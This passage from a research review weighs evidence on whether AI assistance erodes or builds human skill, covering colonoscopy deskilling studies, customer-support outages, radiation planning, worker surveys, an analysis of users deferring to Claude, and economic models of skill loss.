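Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the cause was a loss of skill, endoscopists were missing adenomas in about six more patients per hundred. They kept finding about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per hundred procedures, so the missed growths may have been mostly less serious. But advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to confirm this.

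### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received the tool. Anything else that changed around the start of 2022 could have lowered the rate.

Recorded differences between patients explain little of the 6-percentage-point fall in adenoma detection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. For age alone to produce the fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The share of men rose, which should have increased the detection rate because men have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found an odds ratio of 0.69 (1 would mean no change).

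Unrecorded differences are a bigger concern. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centres had fitted in earlier. This is hard to check because the reason for the colonoscopy is missing for 37% of patients. Endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the study didn't record how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

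The results on AI-on days add to the doubt. Across 20 randomised trials, tools of this kind raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If neither the patients nor the endoscopists had changed, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Patients with fewer adenomas would explain low rates on both kinds of day. A loss of skill could also explain them, but only if the AI did not make up for it. This is possible because the software can only mark growths that the endoscopist brings into view.

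The fall was also very uneven. Among the five female endoscopists, the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The two centres that started with the highest rates also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why some groups fell further than others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the overall rate in the first period was unusually high.

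### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. An endoscopist used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly when none will appear. This would still harm patients, but a reminder might fix it, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

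In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret it more favourably. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the others. An endoscopist might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The study did not measure whether anything else improved, so their interpretation is as speculative as the less favourable one.

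In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that the study may understate the problem. Its detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth that can lead to cancer and is harder to see.

The researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs trials "to determine whether this effect is genuine". They also repeated the paper's point that if using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, the many trials that compare the same endoscopists with and without AI exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, AI seemed to add 3 points compared with days when it was off, but nothing compared with the period before it was introduced.

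### A second study, in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating the Polish study, which Mori also co-wrote. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

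| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Detection improved with AI only in the less experienced group, and neither group was clearly better or worse after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected a lasting gain in both groups. The less experienced group still seems to be 4 points ahead in the last phase, but that average came mostly from four of its seven members, because the other three did 25 or fewer procedures each. The gain disappears after adjusting for differences between endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

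The raw figures show a fall of 1 point for the experienced group, which is the fairer comparison with Poland. A rough confidence interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 3. This is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss is possible.

This study wasn't randomised either. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced endoscopists were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some deskilling. The experienced ones found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian clinics also removed the AI completely, while the Polish endoscopists alternated between working with and without it. If AI mainly changes habits, people who expect it back soon may be slower to resume a full search.

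Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but they compared only six endoscopists. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary, also interprets the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues as learning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal. The Polish and Norwegian results together are enough to justify monitoring unaided detection, but not to conclude that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse.

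### Customer support when the AI went down

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found signs of the opposite effect among customer-support workers. Their study, *Generative AI at Work*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, covers 5,172 chat-support agents at a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small-business owners with technical problems. Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them a tool built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. It read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

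The company did not choose those agents at random. Agents who eventually got the tool were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did, and they reached 2.5 after getting it. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would give the tool credit for a lead that these agents already had. Comparing 2.5 with 2.0 would give it credit for anything they learned from extra months in the job. Because agents started at different times, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could separate these effects with a *difference-in-differences* model:

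problems resolved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of time in the job + β × (has the tool) + random variation

The study compared how agents' productivity changed when they got the tool with how other agents' productivity changed over the same months. It estimated that the tool raised productivity by about 15% overall, and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with the tool performed as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

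These figures measure how agents performed with the software's help. The evidence on skill comes from outages, when agents had to answer customers without its suggestions. An outage is a natural test of how agents work without the software because they can't choose when it happens and are doing their usual job rather than sitting an exam.

During outages, agents were still more productive than they had been before they got the tool. The gain was larger for those who had used it for longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions closely. This is what one would expect if they had learned from the tool, since their productivity should have fallen back during outages if they had only been copying its suggestions.

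The evidence is weaker than a randomised withdrawal test would be, as Tsipursky also notes. Agents improve with time on the job anyway, so the result depends on how well the statistical model separates that improvement from the effect of the tool. Agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been keener to learn in general. An outage comes soon after the last suggestion, so it can't show how much an agent would remember after six months without the tool.

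### Why suggested replies might teach

The tool's developers trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, and marked the chats from the company's best agents. Those agents tend to ask more questions before diagnosing the problem, which takes longer at first but saves them from solving the wrong one. New agents would otherwise rarely see this, because agents work alone. The tool shows them the question an expert would ask next, during a conversation where it is useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the writing of less skilled agents became more like that of skilled ones, although they call this evidence suggestive.

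The cover letter experiments by Lira and colleagues give this explanation some support, because participants learned as much from looking at a good example as from using the AI. A support agent sees many such examples a day, each fitted to a different problem.

Other features of the job may have helped. Agents found out within minutes whether a reply had worked, and they met their manager for feedback once a week. Bonuses for speed and solving problems made up an estimated 20% to 40% of their pay. The tool made no suggestions when it had too little data on a problem, so agents still got some practice answering without it. Tsipursky suggests that the learning may come from revising a reply and seeing the customer's reaction, but says nobody has tested this.

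The most skilled agents had much less to learn from a tool that imitated them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar split in a randomised experiment with customer-service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The weakest performers benefited most from an AI assistant, while the top performers received lower ratings and resolved fewer problems. Random assignment makes it more credible that AI can disrupt experts' work. But the experiment measured workers while they had the assistant, so it does not show whether they gained or lost skill in the long run.

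### Accountants who lost their software

The two colonoscopy studies and the customer-support study cover people who had used AI for months. The effects of much longer use are easier to see with older technology. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

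This is the clearest case of deskilling among these studies, because the accountants had to do the work themselves and found that they couldn't. It also matches Bainbridge's argument that people keep knowledge by using it. But the study covers only one group, so it can't show how common such losses are. Most people would also remember a procedure less well after a ten-year gap, whatever had replaced it, and forgetting a task doesn't mean that relearning it would take long.

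### A year with cancer specialists

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed the introduction of an AI tool for planning radiation treatment at a five-site North American hospital system. A treatment plan has to deliver enough radiation to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The tool produced a draft plan that staff could adjust. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists (the doctors in charge of treatment), 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, who draw up the plans. Over the year, the researchers held 24 interviews and 5 workshops, and watched 52 sessions in which people described their thinking aloud while using the tool.

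Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But one dosimetrist, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is stronger than their evidence allows. Their only test was an informal workshop exercise in which "a couple of" dosimetrists made a plan without AI. It took the dosimetrists longer than it used to, but the researchers report no times from before the tool arrived and had no comparison group. The rest of their evidence for lost skill is what participants said, and people in other studies have often misjudged how AI affected them. Participants also discussed their worries together in the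 workshops, so some may have come to describe their own experience in their colleagues' terms.

The study is better evidence of how working habits change. The researchers saw the dosimetrist make fewer alternatives, so they did not have to rely on her memory. The study also shows why a hospital might miss such a change. Speed and plan quality both looked good, and one administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

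Some participants found their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another set up a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the tool's plan before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet took almost no time, and it made everyone think first and then see how far off they were. Nobody tested whether either habit preserved skill.

### What might separate gains from losses

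Four features of the work could help explain why the results differ: whether people were novices or experts, whether they acted before the AI did, whether they found out how well they had done, and whether they ever had to work without the AI.

| | Novice or expert | Who acts first | Feedback | Work without AI | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists in Poland | Expert | Both at once | On what they find, not on what they miss | On AI-off days | Fell, for disputed reasons |
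| Endoscopists in Norway | Both | Both at once | On what they find, not on what they miss | After removal | No clear change |
| Support agents | Mostly novices gained | AI suggests, person decides | Within minutes, and weekly | In outages and on unfamiliar problems | Rose |
| Accountants | Expert | Software | Not reported | Not for over ten years | Several tasks forgotten |
| Cancer specialists | Both | Usually AI | No single right answer to compare with | Only by choice | Worse, by their own account |

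The first feature fits best. The clearest gain was among people who had a lot to learn, and the reported losses were mainly among people who were already skilled. This is partly because beginners have little skill to lose. They can still miss out on learning, as the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study did, and the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists kept no clear gain from AI. The difference may depend on what the AI displays. A marker on a screen shows an endoscopist where to look this time, while a suggested reply also shows an agent how an expert handles that kind of problem.

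Differences in feedback also fit these findings fairly well. A support agent soon hears from the customer if a suggestion was wrong, but an endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma may never find out, so nothing prompts them to search more carefully with the next patient.

Whether the person or the AI acts first doesn't distinguish these cases. The support tool usually suggested a reply before the agent had written one, yet agents seem to have learned from it. Having the person work first may matter more in tasks like treatment planning, where people learn by comparing several solutions and may stop looking once they see an acceptable one.

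Regular work without AI should protect skill. The accountants had no such work for a decade, and they seem to have suffered the clearest loss. But the Polish endoscopists, whose results are the main evidence of harm, worked without AI on nearly half of their procedures. Either the decline in their results had another cause, or unaided practice isn't enough when people treat it as an interruption and wait for the tool to return.

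Professional Go and chess players study the moves of programs that can beat any human, but they have to play their matches without them. Each match clearly shows how well they play without the program, including whether they have only copied its moves, so they have a strong reason to work out why a move is good. Few jobs test people this way, because most employers want the best result available and have no reason to take the tool away. But the chess training study reported by Knowledge at Wharton suggests that the prospect of playing alone may not be enough to make players learn if help is too easy to get.

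This pattern is a hypothesis, because with four features and only five cases, many other explanations would fit equally well. The cases also differ in tool, length of use and quality of evidence. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. Such a trial could also test one of the features by having some endoscopists review recordings of the adenomas they had missed.

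## Surveys and usage records

Surveys and records of conversations cover far more people than the studies of professionals, and they show what people use AI for when no researcher has set the task. But they rarely include a test of what those people can do without AI.

### Confidence in the AI and critical thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers collected 936 usable examples of tasks, such as preparing a leaflet for patients or fixing a piece of code. They illustrated critical thinking with examples like checking the tone of an email, and participants reported doing some critical thinking for 59% of the tasks.

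Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task. Each extra point went with a halving of the odds of reporting critical thinking (a fall of 0.69 in the log odds). For example, halving the odds turns a 60% chance into about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability went with odds about 30% higher.

This could be a sign of overreliance, but people may also have good reasons to check less. Some participants said that they skipped critical thinking on trivial tasks, such as summarising the minutes of a meeting. The AI usually does such tasks well and little depends on the result, so easy tasks could produce both high confidence and little checking. Lee and colleagues took into account whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, but not how difficult it was. Less checking could also keep confidence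 high, because people who never check an AI's work don't find its mistakes. The researchers say that their analysis does not establish causation.

The survey paper warns that people who save critical thinking for important tasks may get too little practice at it, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to judgement. The survey can't test this because it recorded what people said they did and didn't measure their ability. Some participants also confused less effort overall with less effort in thinking critically, often when they were happy with the AI's answer.

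The written answers are better evidence about the deployment context. Forty-four people mentioned a lack of time. One of them, a sales representative with a daily quota, said they could lose their job if they missed it, so they had little time to think about the AI's output. Another 11 people said that checking was not part of their job. But 116 mentioned wanting to avoid bad outcomes as a reason to think critically, including a pharmacist who could have been suspended for errors in her professional records. These are people's own explanations, but they fit Shaw and Nave's finding that people followed fewer wrong answers when they had feedback and were paid for accuracy.

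### Do weaker reasoners use AI more?

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) examined people's critical thinking performance and how much they used AI. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, people who used AI tools more did worse, especially among the youngest users. Cognitive offloading statistically mediated this association, meaning that it accounted for at least part of it.

We would expect these correlations, including the mediation, if AI use led people to offload more and offloading then weakened their thinking. But they could also arise if people who find reasoning hard offload more and therefore use more AI. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

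Differences in who chooses to use AI can create a misleading gap in test scores, even if AI has no effect on them. Suppose that 100 strong reasoners each score 80 on a test and 100 weaker ones each score 50, whether or not they use AI. If 30 of the strong reasoners and 70 of the weaker ones use AI heavily, the heavy users average 59 and the others 71, a gap of 12 points.

More reassuring evidence has the same problem. Margondai and colleagues cite Benge and Scullin's meta-analysis of 57 studies, which covered more than 400,000 older adults. Those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Using technology may keep the mind active, but people may also stop using it when their memory is failing.

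Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence than a single survey because researchers can account for where each person started. Margondai and colleagues also cite one such study, by Dahmani and Bohbot, in which habitual users of satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. However, some of those people may have turned to navigation software because their sense of direction was already getting worse.

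### What worry is evidence of

In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Margondai and colleagues, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. The question was about AI in general, so people may have been thinking of jobs or privacy rather than skills.

A survey that asked nurses or doctors directly whether they feared losing their skills would be more relevant, but a high figure would still measure only how common the fear was. People may worry about a loss that has not begun, perhaps after reading about the fall in detection among Polish endoscopists, while those who have lost skill may not worry if their work with AI still looks good. Differences between occupations would be just as hard to interpret. If teachers reported losing skills more often than other users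 did, they might be losing more, or they might be quicker to notice because they spend their days watching other people learn.

Worry may also lead people to protect their skills. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 13 people mentioned developing their skills as a reason to think critically. One of them, who used ChatGPT to fix code, made sure he understood the solution so he could fix the code himself next time. If worried people tend to do this, they could lose less skill than people who worry less.

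Reports of worry still help an employer decide which skills to test first, and they show which skills people would be sorry to lose. Reports of a specific change are better evidence than general unease because someone can check them. For example, Ehsan and colleagues could observe how many treatment plans a dosimetrist made.

### The speedup illusion

People can misjudge even a simple effect of AI, such as how much time it saves. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reports a preregistered study with 1,237 American adults and 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, explaining how to boil an egg and summarising an article. One group of 401 predicted how long the tasks would take with and without help. The other 836 did the tasks, some alone and some with GPT-4o.

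People with AI took about as long overall as those without it, although people had expected it to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no detectable difference on the easy ones. People's predictions for working alone were accurate to within a few seconds on average, but tasks with AI took nearly a minute longer than predicted. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it, partly because they had to make sense of a long and technical answer.

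AI did make the work feel easier, lowering reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saving effort for saving time, although they did not test this directly. They also found that people who disliked thinking hard expected AI to save more time. This evidence is weak, since it comes from two questionnaire items that only just reached statistical significance, but it slightly supports the idea that people's existing attitudes to thinking affect how much they use AI.

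The study is limited as evidence about self-reports. It collected predictions rather than recollections, mostly from people who did not do the tasks. All the tasks could be done in under five minutes, and AI may save far more time on longer ones. The study also measured time rather than learning. But time should be easier to judge, because people can check a clock, while they may not find out what they have learned until they have to work alone.

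In the trials that measured learning, people misjudged AI's effect in both directions. Students in Turkey who used the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that it had reduced their learning, and people who practised writing cover letters with AI didn't notice that it had improved theirs. Researchers therefore have to test what people can do, because they can't correct self-reports by assuming that people always overestimate or always underestimate the benefit of AI.

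### Handing over judgement to Claude

Conversation records avoid some of these problems because they show what people asked for, regardless of what they remember or believe about it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they define as people coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

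They used AI models to do the reading. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Four of these scales concern handing over judgement:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving value judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
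| Leaving personal decisions or actions to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Depending on the AI to function day to day | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Anthropic's summary of the study accurately describes severe potential for disempowerment as very rare. But about one conversation in 110 was rated moderate or severe on the second scale, where a moderate rating meant that the person regularly handed over significant decisions. Typical examples were people who asked Claude to write messages to a partner or relative and seemed to send them unchanged. They asked Claude what to do or say and it told them, usually without having pushed them to rely on it.

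The ratings are fairly rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that called every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Even a small error rate can also distort the count of something rare. If one conversation in 2,000 is severe, a model that wrongly flags 0.05% of the others will produce about as many false cases as real ones. The scale for treating the AI as an authority also picked up some conversations in which people demanded that Claude call *them* "master". Sharma and colleagues say their figures should not be read as precise estimates.

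The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that people had actually made judgements or taken actions against their own values, but this is not surprising, because regret was one of those signs. The higher ratings are more informative, because they suggest that a developer who relied on ratings would not learn that people were handing over too much to the AI.

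The study provides little evidence about deskilling, which Sharma and colleagues distinguish from disempowerment. In their view, someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but has not been disempowered. Their scales concern value-laden decisions, so the rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential was 8% to 10% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and close to zero in those about software development. A student who had Claude write all of her code would probably not appear in these figures, even if she learned nothing.

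### What a log misses

A log doesn't show what people could already do without AI. Two people might send Claude the same request to write an apology to a sister and copy out the same reply. One of them, who has written many such letters but is short of time, might lose a little practice. The other has never managed to write one, and might learn from a good example or go on avoiding a skill they need.

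Usage records also contain little about what people do after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations. They consider their figures a likely lower bound because someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to say so. People may also rewrite the AI's draft in another program or discuss it with a friend. If someone stops asking for help with letters after six months, they may have learned to write them, switched to another chatbot or given up writing letters.

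Because the researchers analysed each conversation separately, they could not tell how the cases were spread across people. A rate of one conversation in 100 could mean that everyone hands over a decision now and then, or that one person in 100 does it every time. The second pattern would be much more worrying for those people's skills.

Trends over time are ambiguous for the same reason. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Individual users may have come to rely on Claude more, but different people may also have started using it or rating their conversations. As models improved, users may have had fewer simple failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

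Following consenting users across conversations would settle some of this, but it wouldn't show what they can do without AI. Shen and Tamkin could link the developers' patterns of use to learning only because the developers also took a quiz without AI.

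## Economic models of one worker's skill

No study has followed AI users long enough to see what happens over a career. Ehsan and colleagues spent one year with cancer specialists, and the accountants who forgot routine tasks over a decade had been using ordinary software, not AI. Economists and mathematicians have therefore tried to study the long term with models. They write down rules for how a person learns, forgets and decides when to use AI, then work out how that person's skill would change over many years. These models can show which conditions would make a loss of skill last, but not that workers will lose skill.

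### Trading skill for output

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose skill, *S*, is the amount she produces without AI, on a scale where her full potential is 1. A decision-maker, who may be the worker or her manager, chooses *u*, the share of her work that goes to the AI. Her output is then

output = (1 − *u*) × *S* + *u* × (α + β × *S* − γ × *u*)

The worker does the share 1 − *u* herself, so that part depends on her skill. α (alpha) is what the AI contributes to output regardless of who uses it, and β (beta) is how much more a skilled user gets out of it. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β, because a senior partner gets little more from the AI than a new recruit does. Advising a client on strategy has a low α and a high β. γ (gamma) accounts for the smaller gain from each further task, since people hand over the easiest tasks first.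 All three values depend on the way of working, so the same AI model can have a high β in one office and a low β in another.

Skill grows with practice and fades without it:

change in *S* per year = κ × (1 − *u* − *S*)

If *u* stays the same, skill settles at 1 − *u*, so an analyst who gives half her work to the AI ends up with half her potential skill. κ (kappa) sets how fast skill moves toward that level. Caosun and Aral mostly use κ = 0.3, so skill covers half the distance in about 2.3 years, whether rising or falling.

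Suppose that α, β and γ are all 1, and that the decision-maker values output about 10% less for each year it is delayed. The best choice is then to give the AI 12.5% of the work. Output immediately rises from 1 to 1.11, but skill gradually falls towards 0.875, and after about seven years output drops below its starting level. Output eventually settles 1.6% lower than if the worker had never used AI.

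A decision-maker who foresees all of this will still adopt the AI, because the gains come first. Total discounted output is 1.6% higher than without AI. Abandoning the AI in year eight would not help, since output would drop immediately and the worker would need years to rebuild her skill. In this example, the long-run loss occurs when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range the AI isn't worth using, and above it the AI adds enough to make up for the lost skill. The range is wider for less patient decision-makers and shrinks to nothing for someone who weights all years equally.

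If the worker chose this herself, it is hard to call the result a harm. She accepted slightly lower output later in exchange for higher output now, much as people borrow to buy a house.

### When the manager decides

The outcome is more troubling when the person who chooses how much to use AI isn't the one who loses the skill. In another example, Caosun and Aral compare a worker planning a ten-year career with a manager who expects to stay for three years. The worker would give 14% of her work to the AI and keep 86% of her potential skill. The manager would give the AI 26% of the worker's work, which would reduce her skill to about 75% of its potential. The manager gets credit for the early gains and leaves before the loss of skill is felt.

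Caosun and Aral say that a worker is in the "augmentation trap" if her lifetime payoff is lower than it would have been without AI. In this model, a worker who makes her own decisions can't fall into the trap, because she could always choose not to use AI. A worker whose manager makes the decisions can fall into it if the manager's horizon is much shorter than hers, or if the firm ignores what her skill is worth to her outside the job. For example, a programmer in a city with many employers needs her skill to change jobs, and she may also use it for her own projects or enjoy having it.

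The manager's short horizon alone does not cause the trap in this example. Solving the model with the same values shows output jumping by about 24% and eventually settling about 6% below its starting level. Judged over her own ten-year horizon, the worker is still almost 1% better off than without AI, compared with 2.5% if she had chosen for herself. But if her skill is worth even 4% as much to her outside the job as it produces inside it, she is worse off than without AI. The firm's neglect of that outside value may therefore matter as much as the manager's impatience.

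The model also treats everything the worker produces as her own gain. That fits a freelancer, but an employee on a fixed salary might gain nothing from the early boost in output and still lose the skill. Such an employee would fall into the trap more easily than the worker in the model.

Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's pay to how skilled the team is several years later. Some firms already use share awards that pay out only after a delay. They also propose an experiment in which a firm randomly gives some managers short-term bonuses and others multi-year ones. If they are right, teams under short-term bonuses should use AI more and lose more skill, but only in work where the long-run loss is a risk.

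### A ladder of skill

Aouad and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which people choose how much effort to put in and AI can replace some of that effort. The more effort people put in, the more likely they are to move up a skill level, while forgetting moves them down at a constant rate.

The table gives an invented example with two skill levels. In the long run, the number of workers moving up must equal the number moving down. Without AI, 30% of unskilled workers move up each year and 10% of skilled workers move down, so the workforce settles at one quarter unskilled and three quarters skilled.

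| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of moving up | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Yearly rate of moving down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of workers who are skilled | 75% | 33% |
| Output of a skilled worker | 10 | 11 |
| Output of an unskilled worker | 4 | 7 |
| Average output | 8.5 | 8.33 |

AI raises the output of both skilled and unskilled workers, yet average output falls because far fewer workers are skilled than without AI. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. An employer who compared workers of equal skill with and without AI would find a benefit at every skill level and miss the overall loss.

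The loss also takes a long time to appear. When the AI arrives, 75% of workers are still skilled, so average output jumps to 10. It is still about 9.8 after a year, and takes about 15 years to fall below the original 8.5. A one-year trial would correctly measure a large gain but end too early to detect the loss.

Aouad and colleagues prove that output falls in this way only if AI reduces learning by a lot relative to what it adds to output and people forget fairly quickly. If the workers in the example moved down at a rate of 0.01 a year instead of 0.1, 97% would be skilled without AI and 83% with it, and AI would raise average output from 9.8 to 10.3. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem more with advanced or newly learned skills than with basic ones that people rarely forget.

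The loss can also disappear if the AI gets much better. If it raised skilled workers' output to 12 and unskilled workers' output to 9, the average would be 10, even with only a third of workers skilled. In the two-level version of the model, output can rise, fall and rise again as AI improves. The main analysis assumes people ignore how today's effort affects tomorrow's skill. When Aouad and colleagues let people plan ahead, unskilled workers tried harder, but better AI could still lower output.

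### Why beginners and experts may drift apart

AI often helps less skilled workers most, which narrows the gap between them and their colleagues, but the models suggest that the gap could later widen. Caosun and Aral find that when β is below 1, less skilled workers gain more from AI and so use it more. They then lose skill, which makes AI even more attractive to them. In one example, workers who start with less than a third of their potential skill end up with none, while those who start above that threshold reach their full potential. If a manager with a shorter horizon decides how much AI is used, the threshold rises, so a worker who started just above the original one could end up with no skill instead of full skill. When β is above 1, more skilled workers use AI more than less skilled workers do. Anyone who loses skill then uses AI less and recovers, so workers with the same potential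 end up at the same level.

Aouad and colleagues also find a split between skilled and unskilled workers, but for another reason. Skilled workers in their model can tell when the AI has failed, so they step in and get some practice. Unskilled workers don't notice the failures and may make no effort. The modeled workforce ends up with many people at high and low skill levels and few in between. This fits Bainbridge's point that people need skill to supervise a machine.

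Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, assume no planning, only that people rely on AI more when it does better than they do alone and less when it does worse. In their model, everyone ends up either highly skilled and working alone or unskilled and fully reliant on AI. With the paper's standard values, if a person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the person eventually becomes fully reliant if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold is only a ninth.

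Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, and they present it as a guide to general patterns. The model makes the loss of skill look large because it assumes that anyone who practises without AI will eventually reach perfect skill. Many people stop improving well before that, especially without good teaching.

The best evidence against these predictions comes from customer support, where an AI tool helped less skilled agents most. In Caosun and Aral's model, beginners are at risk when a tool helps the less skilled most. Caosun and Aral suggest using outages to test whether workers have lost skill, but the agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied kept some of their gains during outages. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model does not apply where AI itself builds skill, so an employer would have to find out whether a tool does so before relying on the model's predictions about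 its users.

### Keeping workers as a fallback

In the models so far, the worker matters for her daily output. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, consider a worker who is worse than the AI at the job and is needed mainly when it fails. The firm chooses her "engagement", the share of the work routed through her. More engagement lowers output now, because the AI would have done the work better, but keeps her ready to take over.

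The paper separates two kinds of progress in AI. Capability is how good the AI's output is when it works, and reliability is how often it works. In the model, people learn from working alongside a good AI and from handling its failures. A more reliable AI gives them less practice with failures, so the firm has to involve them more to maintain their skill. With the learning and erosion rates from one of the paper's examples, maintaining skill takes an engagement level of 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, though the numbers are illustrative.

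The model covers two periods. If workers can't change employers, the firm trains them only in the first period, and only to the level it needs when the AI is not working. It puts the most effort into its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and whose pay rises least as they improve. If the firm expects the AI to be more reliable in the second period, it trains workers less. A more capable AI doesn't change the amount of training, because a worker's skill matters only when the AI is not working.

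### Who pays for training when workers can leave

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market won't pay for training that is useful to every employer, because trained workers could leave for a competitor or demand higher wages. Workers have to pay for it themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn.

Singh and colleagues find that this argument holds if workers care little about which job builds their skills. Firms then usually train workers less, and never more, than a firm whose workers can't leave. But if workers care a great deal, firms can use training to attract them. In the main model, firms pay the same market wage for the same skill, so they can't outbid each other, but they can offer jobs in which people get better at the work.

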